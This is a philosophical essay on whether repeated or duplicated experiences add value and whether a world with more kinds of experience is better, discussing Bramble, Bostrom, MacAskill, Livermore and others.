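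Bramble's second answer is that purely repeated pleasures, those that bring "nothing qualitatively new in terms of pleasurableness" into a life, add nothing in themselves to lifetime wellbeing. Porky's pleasures soon become repeats, and on this view living longer after that does not improve his lifetime wellbeing. Love, learning and art keep supplying new pleasures, since no two friends are alike and enjoying Hitchcock's *Vertigo* feels very different from enjoying Kubrick's *2001*. The philosopher Chris Heathwood suggested giving Porky new farms, other animals, bondage equipment and drugs. Bramble doubts this would add many new pleasures, because Porky takes no interest in the animals' personalities or the scenery and so would mostly get the same pleasures by different means.

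Bramble argues that a pleasure has no value in itself when it merely repeats an earlier one. This sounds harsh when applied to favourite pleasures, such as a woman's morning coffee or the scent of a gardenia, which still delights him after perhaps a hundred times. But many apparent repeats contain something new, such as a new topic of conversation over coffee with an old friend. Pure repeats can also be useful, because they relax people, cheer them up and keep them going until the next new pleasure, like "a sort of oil for our joints". He thinks people may mistake this usefulness for value in the pleasure itself.

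If Bramble is right, the contented workers described at the start are much worse off than they believe. A worker who feels the same mild absorption every day gets nearly all the benefit in the first week, even if she lives another thousand years. A hedonist would therefore have a reason to regret the loss of music and humour even if the workers feel as much pleasure as people do now. Each worker's life would also be worth less on the total view, and this doesn't depend on valuing variety across the population.

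But Bramble's theory does not limit how many people can benefit from the same pleasure. If one person feels a certain pleasure for 1,000 hours, only the first hour counts, but if 1,000 people feel it for an hour each, all 1,000 hours count. Officials who combined this theory with the total view, and who could create new minds with few resources, might therefore fill their galaxies with very short lives, each containing the same wonderful hour.

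Choi also repeats a question from the philosopher Willem van der Deijl: if only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, "why would then only some pleasure and pain matter?" Bramble replies that hedonists don't have to make a pleasure's value proportional to how pleasurable it is. In his view, the best reason to be a hedonist is the "experience requirement" that nothing can benefit or harm people without affecting how their experiences feel. This requirement allows repeated pleasures to change how someone feels without benefiting them. His position is therefore consistent, but the requirement gives no reason to ignore repeats, so that reason has to come from cases like Porky's.

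### Repeated pain

Timmerman and Pereira (2019) argue in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* that both ways this view could treat pain lead to problems.

1. *Repeated pains still count.* Pleasure and pain then affect wellbeing in implausibly different ways. The hundredth identical toothache makes a life worse, but the hundredth identical gardenia does not make it better. Timmerman and Pereira add that this has deeply implausible implications for how to maximise wellbeing. For example, someone who had already felt every pleasure open to them could only lose by living on, even if their days were delightful apart from an occasional toothache.
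2. *Repeated pains do not count either.* A life of eternal pleasure can then be just as good for a person as a life of eternal suffering. Imagine twins who have each felt every kind of pleasure and pain by the age of forty, to the same degree. One then repeats the best of the pleasures for ever, and the other repeats the worst of the pains. Neither twin feels anything new, so their lives are equally good.

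Timmerman and Pereira say Bramble can avoid the problem only by giving up the "Non-Repetition Requirement", their name for the claim that purely repeated pleasures add no value. He would then lose his answer to Porky and the most distinctive part of his theory. They conclude that people should accept either ordinary hedonism or a theory on which wellbeing includes more than pleasure and pain.

Bramble's 2016 paper already treats pains and pleasures alike. It ends by describing the most fortunate lives as, roughly, those with a great variety of very pleasurable pleasures and little variety of very painful pains. In *Passé Pains*, Bramble later defends this view at length, though without replying to Timmerman and Pereira by name. He starts with cases of people who feel pain but don't mind it. Regular blood donors don't mind the needle. Turbulence no longer bothers Bramble, though he still finds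 it uncomfortable. In the film *Lawrence of Arabia*, T. E. Lawrence puts out a match with his fingers and explains that the trick is "not minding that it hurts".

The philosopher Gwen Bradford thinks that in such cases the person's attitude cancels the badness of the pain. Bramble thinks the pain has already stopped being bad for the person because it is "just more of the same", and that the person stops minding because they have recognised this, perhaps without putting it into words. He calls such pains objectively boring. They can still do harm by spoiling someone's concentration or causing despair.

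He expects readers to object that more pain is surely worse. He asks them to check that they are not imagining the pain getting deeper, leading to despair or crowding out pleasures. He says animals on factory farms are not a counterexample, because he strongly suspects that their suffering changes and worsens over time. He also denies that the first pain harms a person while the second, identical one does not. He thinks the harm is that their life as a whole included pain of that kind.

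Most of Bramble's examples are mild or brief, and there are other explanations for them. A blood donor, for instance, may stop minding the needle after learning that it is harmless. It is much harder to believe that severe pain stops mattering when it is repeated. Suppose engineers put a digital mind through an hour of agony, restore it from a copy they saved beforehand, and run the same hour again, until they have run it a thousand times. The mind never remembers the earlier hours, so it can't despair at the repetition, and the pain never deepens. On Bramble's view, the last 999 hours are not bad for it in themselves. He could reply that each restored mind starts a new life, in which the pain is new, but it would be strange if the badness of those hours depended on whether the restored mind counts as the same individual.

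Bramble takes a milder view in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, where he says that repeated pleasures make "little or no" contribution to lifetime wellbeing. One of his examples is a person who watches the same silly sitcom over and over, laughing just as hard every time. Another is the philosopher Roger Crisp's oyster, which feels only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, and whose life does not seem to improve with extra years.

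The view that repetition adds little value has very different implications from the view that it adds none. If each repetition is worth 90% of the one before, endless repetition can never be worth more than ten times the first occurrence. This limits the value of Porky's life, but the gardenia still adds some value. The twins' lives are no longer equally good, because eternal pleasure adds value and eternal pain subtracts it. But the value of each repetition can also decline without limiting the total. If the second occurrence is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total passes ten times the value of the first after about 12,000 repetitions and keeps growing, so Porky's life eventually becomes the better one.

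Defenders of the milder view therefore have to specify how fast value declines, and they still face a problem with pain. Under the 90% rule, an eternity of identical agonies is only ten times as bad as one of them. Anyone who finds this unacceptable could discount only pleasures, but would then have to defend a difference between pleasure and pain, though a weaker one than the difference Timmerman and Pereira find implausible.

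### Three hundred years at forty-two

People often say that repetition is bad because it gets boring. The philosopher Bernard Williams made boredom central to his argument against living for ever. He discusses a play about Elina Makropulos, who at 42 takes an elixir that stops her ageing. After 300 years she is intolerably bored and refuses to take it again. Williams thought that everything that could happen and make sense to a particular woman of 42 had already happened to her.

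*Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* sets out the argument that living forever would lead to intolerable boredom. On this argument, people need new types of experience to avoid such boredom, but only finitely many types are open to any one person, so someone who lived forever would run out.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects the first step. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which satisfy a person only a limited number of times, from repeatable ones, which a person can enjoy fully and still want again later. His own repeatable pleasures include a Bach partita for solo violin and the feeling of fog surrounding him in Golden Gate Park. Even these could become dull if they came too close together, so an immortal would have to space them out and rotate them. Another philosopher, Brian Ribeiro, finds this hopelessly short-sighted. He says no earthly enjoyment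 could survive endless repetition, since even a billion years would use up none of eternity.

Fischer and Ribeiro disagree about whether a person would go on enjoying the Bach, while Bramble asks whether the enjoyment would still add anything to the person's life. These questions are separate because a pleasure's value, unlike boredom, is not a feeling. Porky is never bored, by stipulation, but on Bramble's view his later years still add nothing to his life. A person can also fail to enjoy activities that have not lost their value through repetition. *Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* describes the writer Andrew Solomon, who during a severe depression scheduled parties, time with friends and activities he had never tried, and enjoyed none of them because he was too ill.

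Bramble does suggest a connection between boredom and declining value. People who listen only to the Beatles soon enjoy them less, so variety helps keep pleasures enjoyable. He also speculates that people lose interest partly because they sense that there are fewer new pleasures left to find. If so, boredom would be a rough indicator of declining value. But engineers could easily interfere with this indicator by removing a mind's capacity for boredom or erasing its memory of the partita after every performance. Either change would answer Williams's worry but not Bramble's, because the pleasure would still be a repeat.

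In replies to readers published after the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes a choice between an extremely long life full of different wonderful experiences and one spent repeating the best single moment you could ever have. He thinks many people would not choose the repetition, even if they knew it would never bore them. He is probably right about many people's preferences, though some of them may be imagining the boredom anyway, as with the Drab Eternity.

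### What people say they want

Surveys give some idea of how much variety people want in their lives. In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries whether their ideal life would be happy, meaningful or psychologically rich. A psychologically rich life is one of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. Depending on the country, roughly 7% to 17% chose the psychologically rich life. In a second study, 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans named their biggest regret and said how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

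A substantial minority care a lot about variety, but most people don't put it first when forced to choose. This is hard to interpret because someone who picks the happy life may assume that it would also be varied, since few people can picture being happy for decades while doing the same thing.

Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues looked for benefits of emotional diversity in *Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem* (2014). They measured it with a formula that ecologists use for the diversity of species. A person scores higher if they feel many different emotions and feel them about equally often. In two studies with more than 37,000 respondents in total, people with higher scores tended to have less depression and fewer visits to the doctor, after allowing for their average levels of positive and negative emotion. Both studies compared different people at one time, so they could not show that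 emotional diversity improved anyone's health.

In *Emodiversity* (2017), Nicholas Brown and James Coyne reanalysed the data and concluded that the link might be little more than an artefact of the calculations. They questioned whether the formula suited emotions at all, and traced the apparent effects to statistical errors. They argued that in one study, Quoidbach and colleagues had not properly tested what emotional diversity added to a model that already included simpler measures. The other study's result probably came from suppression, in which a measure seems to predict an outcome only because of how it overlaps with other measures in the model.

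Even a much stronger result would not settle whether repeating an experience adds value. If varied emotions kept people healthy, variety would be useful in the way Bramble's coffee is, and a pill with the same effect could replace it. People's choices are better evidence if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but even then they show only that variety is good for those who want it, and the contented workers do not.

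### Two brains in the same state

Before asking whether repeating an experience in another mind adds value, we need to ask whether such repetition is possible. If two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there might be two experiences or only one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. On Unification, the two brains produce a single experience, much as two printed copies of a novel contain one story. The question is about the number of experiences rather than the number of people, since one might think that two people could share one experience.

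Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain creates no further pain, so added pain cannot be an objection to copying it. Torturing someone would likewise cause no additional pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere, which he finds far-fetched. He also thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case, according to current physics, every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere, whatever anybody does. If Unification were true, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist already.

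He also makes an argument about evidence. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers will read 3.1 degrees because their instruments are faulty or they are hallucinating. On Duplication, those observers are rare, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence that the temperature is about 2.7. On Unification, each exact experience exists only once, however many brains have it, so experiences of reading 3.1 are as common as experiences of reading 2.7, and a reading gives an astronomer almost no evidence about the actual temperature.

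Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains with identical inputs on an operating table. A surgeon swaps their parts one by one until each brain's matter has moved to the other side. You never seem to jump across, so Zuboff infers that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, whether one describes the brains as having changed places or as having exchanged their matter.

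Bostrom argues that dividing a conscious computer can duplicate its experience. He imagines sliding insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, so that each half runs the same program. The insulation blocks no current, because none was crossing between the halves, but the halves could now respond to different inputs. Bostrom concludes that there are now two experiences instead of one. (He also argues that if the components are unreliable, there can be a fraction of an experience.) Officials who accepted both this conclusion and the total view could double the happiness in a computer by dividing it this way.

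That result is strange, but it seems easier to accept than the conclusion that copying a brain in agony creates no pain. Duplication is only a claim about how many experiences there are, so a person can agree that two identical brains have two experiences and still ask whether the second adds as much value as the first.

### Bliss with different wallpaper

Scott Alexander's short story "Answer to Job" uses something like Unification to explain why God allows suffering. God tells Job that if identity depends on computation, two people whose experience consists entirely of bliss are one person, so a second perfectly blissful person would add nothing. To create more good, God has to create different people, including Job, whose life contains a lot of misery but is good overall. As MacAskill points out, God gives up nothing by creating Job, because the only alternative is to create nobody. Officials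 with limited resources, however, would have to choose between Job and somebody happier.

MacAskill shows that Unification would not protect the kind of variety that people care about, even though it gives exact copies of an experience no value. The officials would begin with the experience that had the most welfare per unit of resources. A copy in which a background object was a slightly different shade would be a new experience, and would add almost as much value as the first.

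In the officials' earlier choice, the best of 1,000 kinds of experience yielded 1.001 units of welfare and the others 1.000. On Unification, a thousand exact copies of the best would be worth only 1.001 units, while one experience of each kind would be worth 1,000.001. But a thousand versions of the best experience, differing only in the wallpaper, would be worth 1,001, so the officials would choose those. Varying thirty small background details, each with two possible settings, would give them more than a billion versions.

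The natural response is that a change of wallpaper shouldn't count as a new experience. That requires replacing exact sameness with a standard for how different two experiences must be. Bramble has the same problem within a single life. Choi asks how Bramble can call Porky's pleasures insufficiently diverse without a criterion for diversity. If very small differences count, Porky can have new pleasures indefinitely, but if only large ones count, a second close friendship might add nothing to the first. The philosopher Timothy Chappell similarly argues against Williams that whether hearing an opera twice is a repetition depends on how one describes it. Williams could answer that some differences don't matter. After three centuries of love affairs with men from various countries, Elina Makropulos would hardly be refreshed by an affair with a man from one more country.

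All this suggests that similarity should be a matter of degree. On MacAskill and Tarsney's Saturation View, exact and nearly exact copies lose value in the same gradual way, so two copies of a blissful life are still much better than one.

MacAskill also argues that anyone who would want variety within their own life should want it across lives, so if we would not repeat one blissful moment throughout our own lives, we should not want the universe to repeat it either. Utilitarians have traditionally denied that the boundaries between people matter much in themselves, and he suggests that perhaps, morally speaking, "we are all living one life". He says he wouldn't rely too heavily on the metaphysics. Many people will also think it important that a person who repeats one moment for ever misses all the other experiences they could have had, whereas the moment is new to each of a trillion people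 who have it once.

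## Whether a wider range of experience makes a world better

Bramble's view of repeated pleasures gives no reason to object if a trillion people each have the same wonderful hour once. Anyone who still thinks something is missing has to be judging the world as a whole. They need to claim that if two worlds contain equally many people at the same levels of welfare, the world with more kinds of good experience is better.

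The claim is that variety makes a world better in itself, apart from any happiness or safety it might bring. It leaves open how much variety is worth. A person could accept it and still refuse to give up one happy afternoon for a new kind of experience, using variety only to choose between otherwise equally good worlds.

### Angels and stones

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas considered the argument that because an angel is better than a stone, two angels must be better than an angel and a stone. First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference* quotes his reply that "two natures are better than one only". He thought the universe becomes more perfect by containing more natures, not more individuals of the same nature.

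Aquinas goes further than the claim above, because swapping an angel for a stone gives up something much better to gain a second kind of thing, and a stone feels nothing. His reasons are also religious. He holds that creatures resemble God more closely if they can do good to each other as well as be good, and that they can do good to each other only if some are superior to others.

MacAskill places his view in a long tradition, which the Forethought essay traces through Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz. The historian Arthur Lovejoy called its central idea the principle of plenitude: a perfectly good and all-powerful creator would make every kind of good thing, not just the best kind. This would explain why God made worms as well as angels. The tradition is evidence that many people have found variety attractive. But an all-powerful creator gives up nothing by adding worms, so the tradition doesn't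 help much with deciding what to sacrifice for variety.

### Copied Colonies

Livermore describes a case in which variety has a clear drawback. An advanced society wants to settle other solar systems. None of the planets is habitable, so people will live on huge vessels that each orbit a star and support about a million people indefinitely. Humans can survive the journey only as frozen embryos. When a vessel arrives, robots thaw and incubate the embryos and raise the children, who grow up to have families and continue the colony.

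The society has two options. Under the Identical Plan, it selects one set of a million embryos and splits each embryo into many identical twins, so that every vessel starts with the same population. Under the Unique Plan, every vessel gets a different million embryos. The Identical Plan is much easier, so it produces many more vessels and more people with lives worth living. But the colonies will all be extremely similar, even after a long time.

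Livermore's stipulations remove the obvious practical reasons to prefer the Unique Plan. Different populations might cope with different disasters, so variety could reduce the risk of losing them all. Livermore stipulates that the extra vessels more than make up for this advantage, even for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. The colonists might also become discouraged if they knew that people on thousands of other vessels were writing almost the same novels, so Livermore stipulates that they know about the copies and don't mind.

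Someone could reply that they *should* mind, and that their lives are worse for it whether they mind or not. To block this reply, Livermore measures welfare only by how people feel or by what they actually want. Welfare is also distributed the same way under both plans. By stipulation, then, the Identical Plan contains more total welfare, and nothing about individual lives counts against it. Livermore still thinks the greater variety of lives in the Unique Plan is a reason to prefer it.

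This case avoids a problem with MacAskill's world of identical people. Copies of Cleo would have no Ben to marry, so they might be worse off than she was, but each of Livermore's colonists has a million different neighbours. But it is hard to believe that a million children on one vessel would grow up to live almost the same lives as their twins on another. Readers who doubt this may be comparing two varied futures without realising it.

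Livermore calls the resulting view "heteric welfarism", from the Greek for "different". Heteric welfarists care about how much welfare there is, how fairly people share it, and how widely it extends over different kinds of experience. "Homic" views, from the Greek for "same", leave out the last of these. Livermore compares the disagreement to one about equality. In a society where nobody minds inequality and an extra dollar does a rich person as much good as a poor one, dividing the money differently would not change total welfare, but egalitarians would still prefer an equal division. Similarly, a heteric welfarist can prefer the Unique Plan even though its total welfare is lower.

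Livermore also compares variety with population size. People who think more good lives are better want the good things in the world to extend further. Wanting more kinds of good experience is another way of wanting this, and Livermore finds both attitudes "affirming". The comparison explains the view better than it supports it, because an extra happy life is at least good for the person who lives it, while an extra kind of experience need not be better for anyone than another experience of a familiar kind.

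### Species, cultures and the last rhinoceros

The view resembles some ideas in environmental ethics, such as the ecocentrist claim that species, ecosystems and landscapes matter in their own right. But for Livermore, a species adds to variety only so far as its members experience the world in a distinctive way. If plants have no experiences, the extinction of a rare orchid matters only through its effects on creatures that do. Two species of beetle whose lives felt almost the same would add little more variety than one.

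Heteric welfarism also gives no special weight to the past, whereas conservationists usually want to protect the animals and places that history has produced. Livermore says variety is also a reason to create new ways of experiencing the world, perhaps through substitutes for extinct animals, synthetic life, or artificial minds if these can be conscious. There may be stronger reasons against any of these. But if engineers could replace a forest's animals with equally happy new ones whose experiences differed more, a heteric welfarist would have a reason to approve, though the idea would horrify most conservationists.

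Livermore applies the same reasoning to humans. The extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss if they experienced the world differently from modern people. The disappearance of languages, religions and ways of life may be a loss too. Livermore cites an estimate that 90% of today's languages will be extinct or severely endangered within a century.

Variety may not be all that people care about when a culture disappears. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) discusses an "assimilation machine" imagined by the philosopher Neil Levy, which painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. They may be better off afterwards, but once the last of them has gone through the machine, their culture is gone. Many people find this sad. Levy argues that a love of variety cannot fully explain the sadness, because losing one culture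 makes only a small difference to variety in a world with many. He adapts this argument from one that Elliott Sober made about species.

Levy's point also applies to the contented workers. If only variety mattered, it would be fine to replace humour with a new kind of experience as good and as unlike everything else. Someone who would still miss humour values humour itself, and would need an argument for that as well as for variety.

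*Rarity and Endangerment*, by the philosopher Simon James, describes Maria, who sees a rhino called Tukul at a zoo and finds him wonderful. When the keeper tells her that he is one of the last Javan rhinos, she thinks he is precious as well. James doubts that rarity makes Tukul more valuable for his own sake, and suspects that it only draws attention to value the rhino already had. Rarity can give an animal value in other ways, for instance because the animal might breed and help save its species.

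James (2024) argues in *Rarity and Endangerment* that the last member of a sentient species can have a special "lifeworld value". When it dies, very little survives of its way of experiencing the world, and this can be bad. Livermore notes that James has not endorsed any general claim about the diversity of experience. Someone can regret the end of rhino experience without thinking that anyone should fill the universe with as many kinds of experience as possible. James's more limited claim may be enough for people who mainly fear the loss of existing kinds, but it gives them no reason to want kinds that have never existed.

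### The moment that nobody has

MacAskill, by contrast, does want these unknown kinds of experience. In the Forethought essay, he asks readers to imagine a moment of love, insight or spiritual communion so wonderful that they would give up years of ordinary happiness to have it. Some other moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the universe contains the better moment over and over, and nobody ever has the first one. This seems to him a tremendous loss.

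The example is persuasive partly because it sacrifices so little welfare. Suppose the repeated moment is worth 1,000 units of welfare, the missing one is worth 999, and there are resources for a billion moments. Producing the missing moment once would reduce total welfare by one unit in a trillion. A person could accept that loss and still refuse to give up much more welfare for variety. It is also hard to know how much variety is enough, because a universe with a billion different moments would still leave out many others that were almost as good.

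The example may also mislead readers who imagine the moment vividly, because they will probably want to have it and feel sorry to miss it. But each person in the repetitive universe has a slightly better one. To test the claim about variety, readers have to set aside any wish to have both moments themselves.

### From one life to many

MacAskill next argues that people who want variety within their own lives should also want it across lives. He supports this with the idea of an impartial observer, which C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare used to argue for utilitarianism. The observer compares worlds by imagining living through every life in each, one after another. If you would not want to live Cleo's life a trillion times and never live Ada's or Ben's, perhaps the world of Cleos is worse than a varied one.

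A lot depends on what the observer remembers. If the observer remembered every previous life, the second Cleo would feel familiar and the thousandth might be unbearable. But no Cleo has such memories, so the observer's tedium would not be part of the world. If the observer forgot each life before the next began, every Cleo would seem new. A reader of Forethought's replies to critics considers a similar choice and would pick an amazing experience over a slightly less amazing one, given no memory of having had either before.

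MacAskill's argument therefore requires an observer who knows that each life will seem new and still wants a range of lives. Some people would want this, and boredom doesn't explain their preference. But fewer people would want it than would object to reliving a single moment for ever, and those who don't want a range of lives have not made any obvious mistake.

Another reader of those replies objects that people are much more inclined to judge a life as a whole than to judge a world that way. For example, many people would prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even if both contain equal happiness, but few would think a universe is better if its unhappiest inhabitants live first. The parts of a life belong to one person, who can look forward to some of them and remember others. People who have never heard of each other don't have this connection, so some preferences about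 a single life don't carry over to a world, and the preference for variety could be one of them.

MacAskill gives a speculative argument for treating very similar lives as partly one life. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, roughly whether a future person's memories, intentions and character continue yours through a causal chain. MacAskill imagines that a teletransporter glitch breaks this chain, but a perfect psychological copy of you appears at the other end by luck. If that person would still be you, survival does not require the causal chain. In that case, very similar people in distant galaxies may also be, to some degree, parts of the same life, and a trillion Cleos would be rather like one Cleo having the same experiences over and over.

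This view suits the case of copies well because it connects only people who are very alike. But it also implies that someone about to die could expect to survive if a stranger in another galaxy happened to have the same mind. Many people would rather say that the stranger is someone else.

### The first *David*

MacAskill also appeals to the special value of first instances. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and replicas seem to matter less as their number grows. Reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. He suggests that the same may be true of lives and experiences. People who think that only welfare matters could accept this too, by saying that the *David* was special because it made a new type of experience possible.

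One reader of the Forethought essay thinks new things can be great, but only when somebody can enjoy their novelty. If a polar bear in the Arctic walks a route that no polar bear has walked before, and its welfare is exactly the same as on any other route, the reader doesn't care that the route is new.

MacAskill's examples also have other possible explanations. Michelangelo had to imagine the *David*, while a copyist only has to measure it. The first people to reach the pole did not know whether they could get there. An engineer who invents a new pleasure may have achieved something similar, but a mind does not achieve anything by feeling that pleasure.

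Whether a work is an original also depends on its history, while variety does not. Curators would be upset to learn that their *David* was a perfect replica and that the original was elsewhere. But the world would contain the same variety of statues whichever of the two Michelangelo carved. A closer comparison is between a world with the *David* and the *Pietà* and a world with two *Davids*. Many people would prefer the world with both works, and their preference doesn't depend on which came first. However, they may be thinking of visitors who would like to see both.

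MacAskill's last argument is that valuing variety helps solve several problems in population ethics, including the Repugnant Conclusion. As the polar-bear reader observes, this is mainly an argument for the Saturation View in particular. If the theory does solve these problems, people unpersuaded by the examples above may still have a reason to accept it.

### Whether variety is only useful

Some people reject all these arguments because they think variety is good only for its effects. A reader of Forethought's newsletter points out that a diverse society produces more new ideas and is less likely to get stuck in a bad state. People who have found variety useful all their lives may still want it in imaginary cases where it has no use. MacAskill agrees that variety is often useful, but says Homogeneity still seems worse to him after taking this into account. A commenter on his replies objects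 that the sense of loss about the missing moment could itself come from the usefulness of new experiences.

Asking people to consult their feelings again would not easily settle whether variety makes a world better. But even if a preference exists because it was useful, its object may still be good in itself. People probably enjoy sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, and that doesn't make the taste of a ripe peach any less good. The desire for variety could have a similar history. The taste of the peach is good for the person eating it, though, while variety across distant colonies doesn't seem to be good for anyone in particular.

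Another explanation is that people like variety as a precaution, in case they are wrong about what is valuable. This could explain why someone would want a mixture of things that *might* be good, but not why they would want a mixture of things they were certain were good. MacAskill's Variety consists of excellent lives by definition, so a person who fully accepted the definition and still preferred Variety would not be hedging. But it is hard to be sure that one has fully accepted it, especially when the lives belong to creatures nobody has met.

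The explanations matter in practice because they imply different policies for the far future. If variety is only useful, or only a precaution, the officials should keep it while they still have things to learn and then drop it. If variety is good in itself, they have a reason to keep it permanently.

### Better for nobody

Thornley's objection, that changing Homogeneity into Variety would harm somebody and help nobody, does not depend on where the preference for variety comes from. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he asks what anyone could say to the person who is harmed. If the officials made the change, they could point out that the universe is now more varied. But none of its inhabitants benefits from or cares about this, and the officials wouldn't care either if they had to live there.

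Livermore accepts that heteric welfarism conflicts with two standard principles. One says that two worlds are equally good if everybody has the same welfare in both. Any view on which variety matters must reject this. The other is the Pareto principle, which a heteric welfarist must also sometimes reject, unless variety is only a tiebreaker. Both principles still hold between equally diverse worlds.

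Livermore compares this with a familiar objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, a change that makes the rich worse off and helps nobody is an improvement in at least one respect. Egalitarians usually accept this and add that the change may still be bad overall. Defenders of variety can say the same about a small gain in variety that comes with a large loss of welfare, but they still have to accept that some gains in variety are worth a loss to somebody.

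MacAskill replies that strict Pareto would rule out much more than the value of variety. Suppose that destroying every coral reef that nobody will ever visit would make each person's life better by the value of one extra biscuit, and that no animal would suffer or lose any happiness. According to strict Pareto, the world would be better without the reefs. The same goes for great works of art that nobody will see again and truths that nobody will use. Anyone who thinks that any of these losses could outweigh the biscuits has rejected strict Pareto, so only people who would accept all of these losses can consistently use it against variety.

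In Forethought's replies to critics, MacAskill also compares Variety to a single life. If someone chooses a life of many different experiences, some moments will be less good than they could have been. It would be strange for their self at one of those moments to complain, because their life as a whole is richer. MacAskill thinks a person in Variety who has less than the best possible life is in much the same position.

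This comparison is imperfect because when I have a less pleasant Tuesday for the sake of a more varied year, I also get the rest of the year, but Ada does not get Ben's life in return for having a worse one of her own. Another commenter on Forethought's newsletter therefore accuses MacAskill of ignoring the separateness of persons, a charge more often made against utilitarianism. On the total view, each person's happiness matters for that person's sake, whereas on the Saturation View, how much it matters depends partly on whether other people have had the same sort of happiness.

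MacAskill relies here on the utilitarian denial that the boundaries between people matter much, and he distinguishes two ways to develop it. A "disuniting" approach, the philosopher John Broome's term, divides lives into moments, values each separately and adds up the results, which leads naturally to the total view. A "uniting" approach treats everyone as part of one collective person, whose life can be repetitive. Both approaches share this denial, so it is not by itself a reason to value variety. A utilitarian who adds up moments can accept everything MacAskill says about personal identity and still choose Homogeneity.

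### Choosing who will exist

Thornley's question is hardest to answer when the same people exist in both worlds, but in Copied Colonies the two plans mostly create different people. If the society chooses the Unique Plan, hardly any of its colonists can complain that they would have been better off under the Identical Plan, because most of them would never have been born under it. Many choices about which digital minds to create would be like this. The officials would not be taking anything away from existing people, so the Pareto principle would not determine their choice.

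This makes the objection harder to state, but doesn't defeat it. Suppose the society could create either a million very happy people or a million different people who were only fairly happy. Most people think it would be better to create the very happy ones, although neither choice makes any particular person better off. So most people already believe one world can be better than another without being better for anybody. Livermore avoids the issue by assuming such comparisons make sense.

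An opponent of variety can answer that somebody feels the extra happiness in the happier world, whereas nobody feels the variety across colonies that never contact each other. Some critics conclude that people who value variety have unconsciously imagined a spectator who sees all the colonies and enjoys the contrast. According to these critics, such people treat a pattern as if it could benefit from something, and would make real people worse off for its sake. The criticism holds that it should be possible to restate any claim about value as a claim about what some being feels.

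Total utilitarianism has trouble with this test too, because nobody feels the sum of everyone's happiness. The best reply is that the sum is made up of things people do feel, while a penalty for similarity depends on a relation between lives that no one may ever notice. This difference is real, but inequality between people who never hear of each other is also a relation that nobody notices, so a critic who relies on this test would have to deny that equality matters in itself.

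But the criticism misdescribes what Livermore believes. A heteric welfarist can think that a varied world is better without thinking that the universe enjoys variety, just as an egalitarian can value equality without thinking that society as a whole enjoys it. The remaining disagreement is the one Thornley raised, about whether a world can be better without being better for anyone, and calling variety a fictional beneficiary adds no further argument.

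### A capsule with three objects

The philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds without inhabitants, one exceedingly beautiful and the other as ugly as possible, and thought the beautiful one was better even though nobody would ever see it. Livermore sees no moral difference between these worlds, because in heteric welfarism only experience gives a world moral significance. This raises a difficulty for Livermore, since nobody experiences the variety of the colonies either. Livermore can reply that this variety is at least a pattern in experiences, whereas Moore's worlds contain no experiences. The position is consistent, though it may seem too generous to people who think all value has to be felt, and too strict to people who agree with Moore.

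Baum and Owe are closer to Moore. They imagine that the universe is about to end and that humanity can preserve either three cups or a cup, a ball and a shoe in an indestructible space capsule. They would send one of each, although nobody will ever see them. These objects might matter only as the last relics of humanity, in the way that Napoleon's hat matters because he wore it, so Baum and Owe replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, unknown objects that can exist only inside the capsule. They still prefer one of each, even if a random process makes the selection, and conclude that at least some diversity is good in itself.

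Many people would probably choose the same way, but it is unclear how much this shows. Someone who takes one of each from a box of chocolates may do the same with blarghs out of habit, or because a mixed set seems more interesting to think about. If the preference is just as strong for objects that feel nothing, it may not be a response to the value of experience. Baum and Owe also consider sending three people whose lives would be equally good whatever else was in the capsule. They would choose a more diverse three. This case is closer to Livermore's claim, though here too the people choosing may be thinking about what they would like humanity to leave behind.

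The philosopher George Sher dismisses the intrinsic value of social diversity as a matter of aesthetic taste. Baum and Owe reply that nearly every claim about intrinsic value rests on intuition, so this is no special problem for diversity. That seems right, but people's intuitions about pain are much firmer and more widely shared than their intuitions about blarghs.

### Twins and rare cultures

If variety matters, unusual people might seem to matter more than ordinary ones. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter, whose identical twin has a very similar life, asks whether they therefore have less moral worth than other people. On MacAskill's view, two copies of a good life are worth almost twice as much as one, so having one twin makes practically no difference. But the question is harder to dismiss for larger groups of people with similar lives.

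Livermore imagines that doctors have only enough medicine to save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large and uniform one. Variety gives them a reason to save the small group, but choosing for that reason seems not to treat people with equal respect. Livermore considers whether people who did not yet know who they would be might agree to a rule favoring the small group as insurance. They might well want insurance against being poor or ill, but it is unclear why they would want it against being unusual, since unusual people can be rich and powerful.

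Livermore suggests that equal respect may be important enough to decide how doctors should use the medicine. Variety might matter more in deciding who gets a scarce fertility treatment, which partly determines who will be born. This division seems sensible, and it fits the worry about simplification, which is mostly about what kinds of minds people will create. But it doesn't fully remove the conflict, because the couples who want the treatment already exist and have an equal claim to it.

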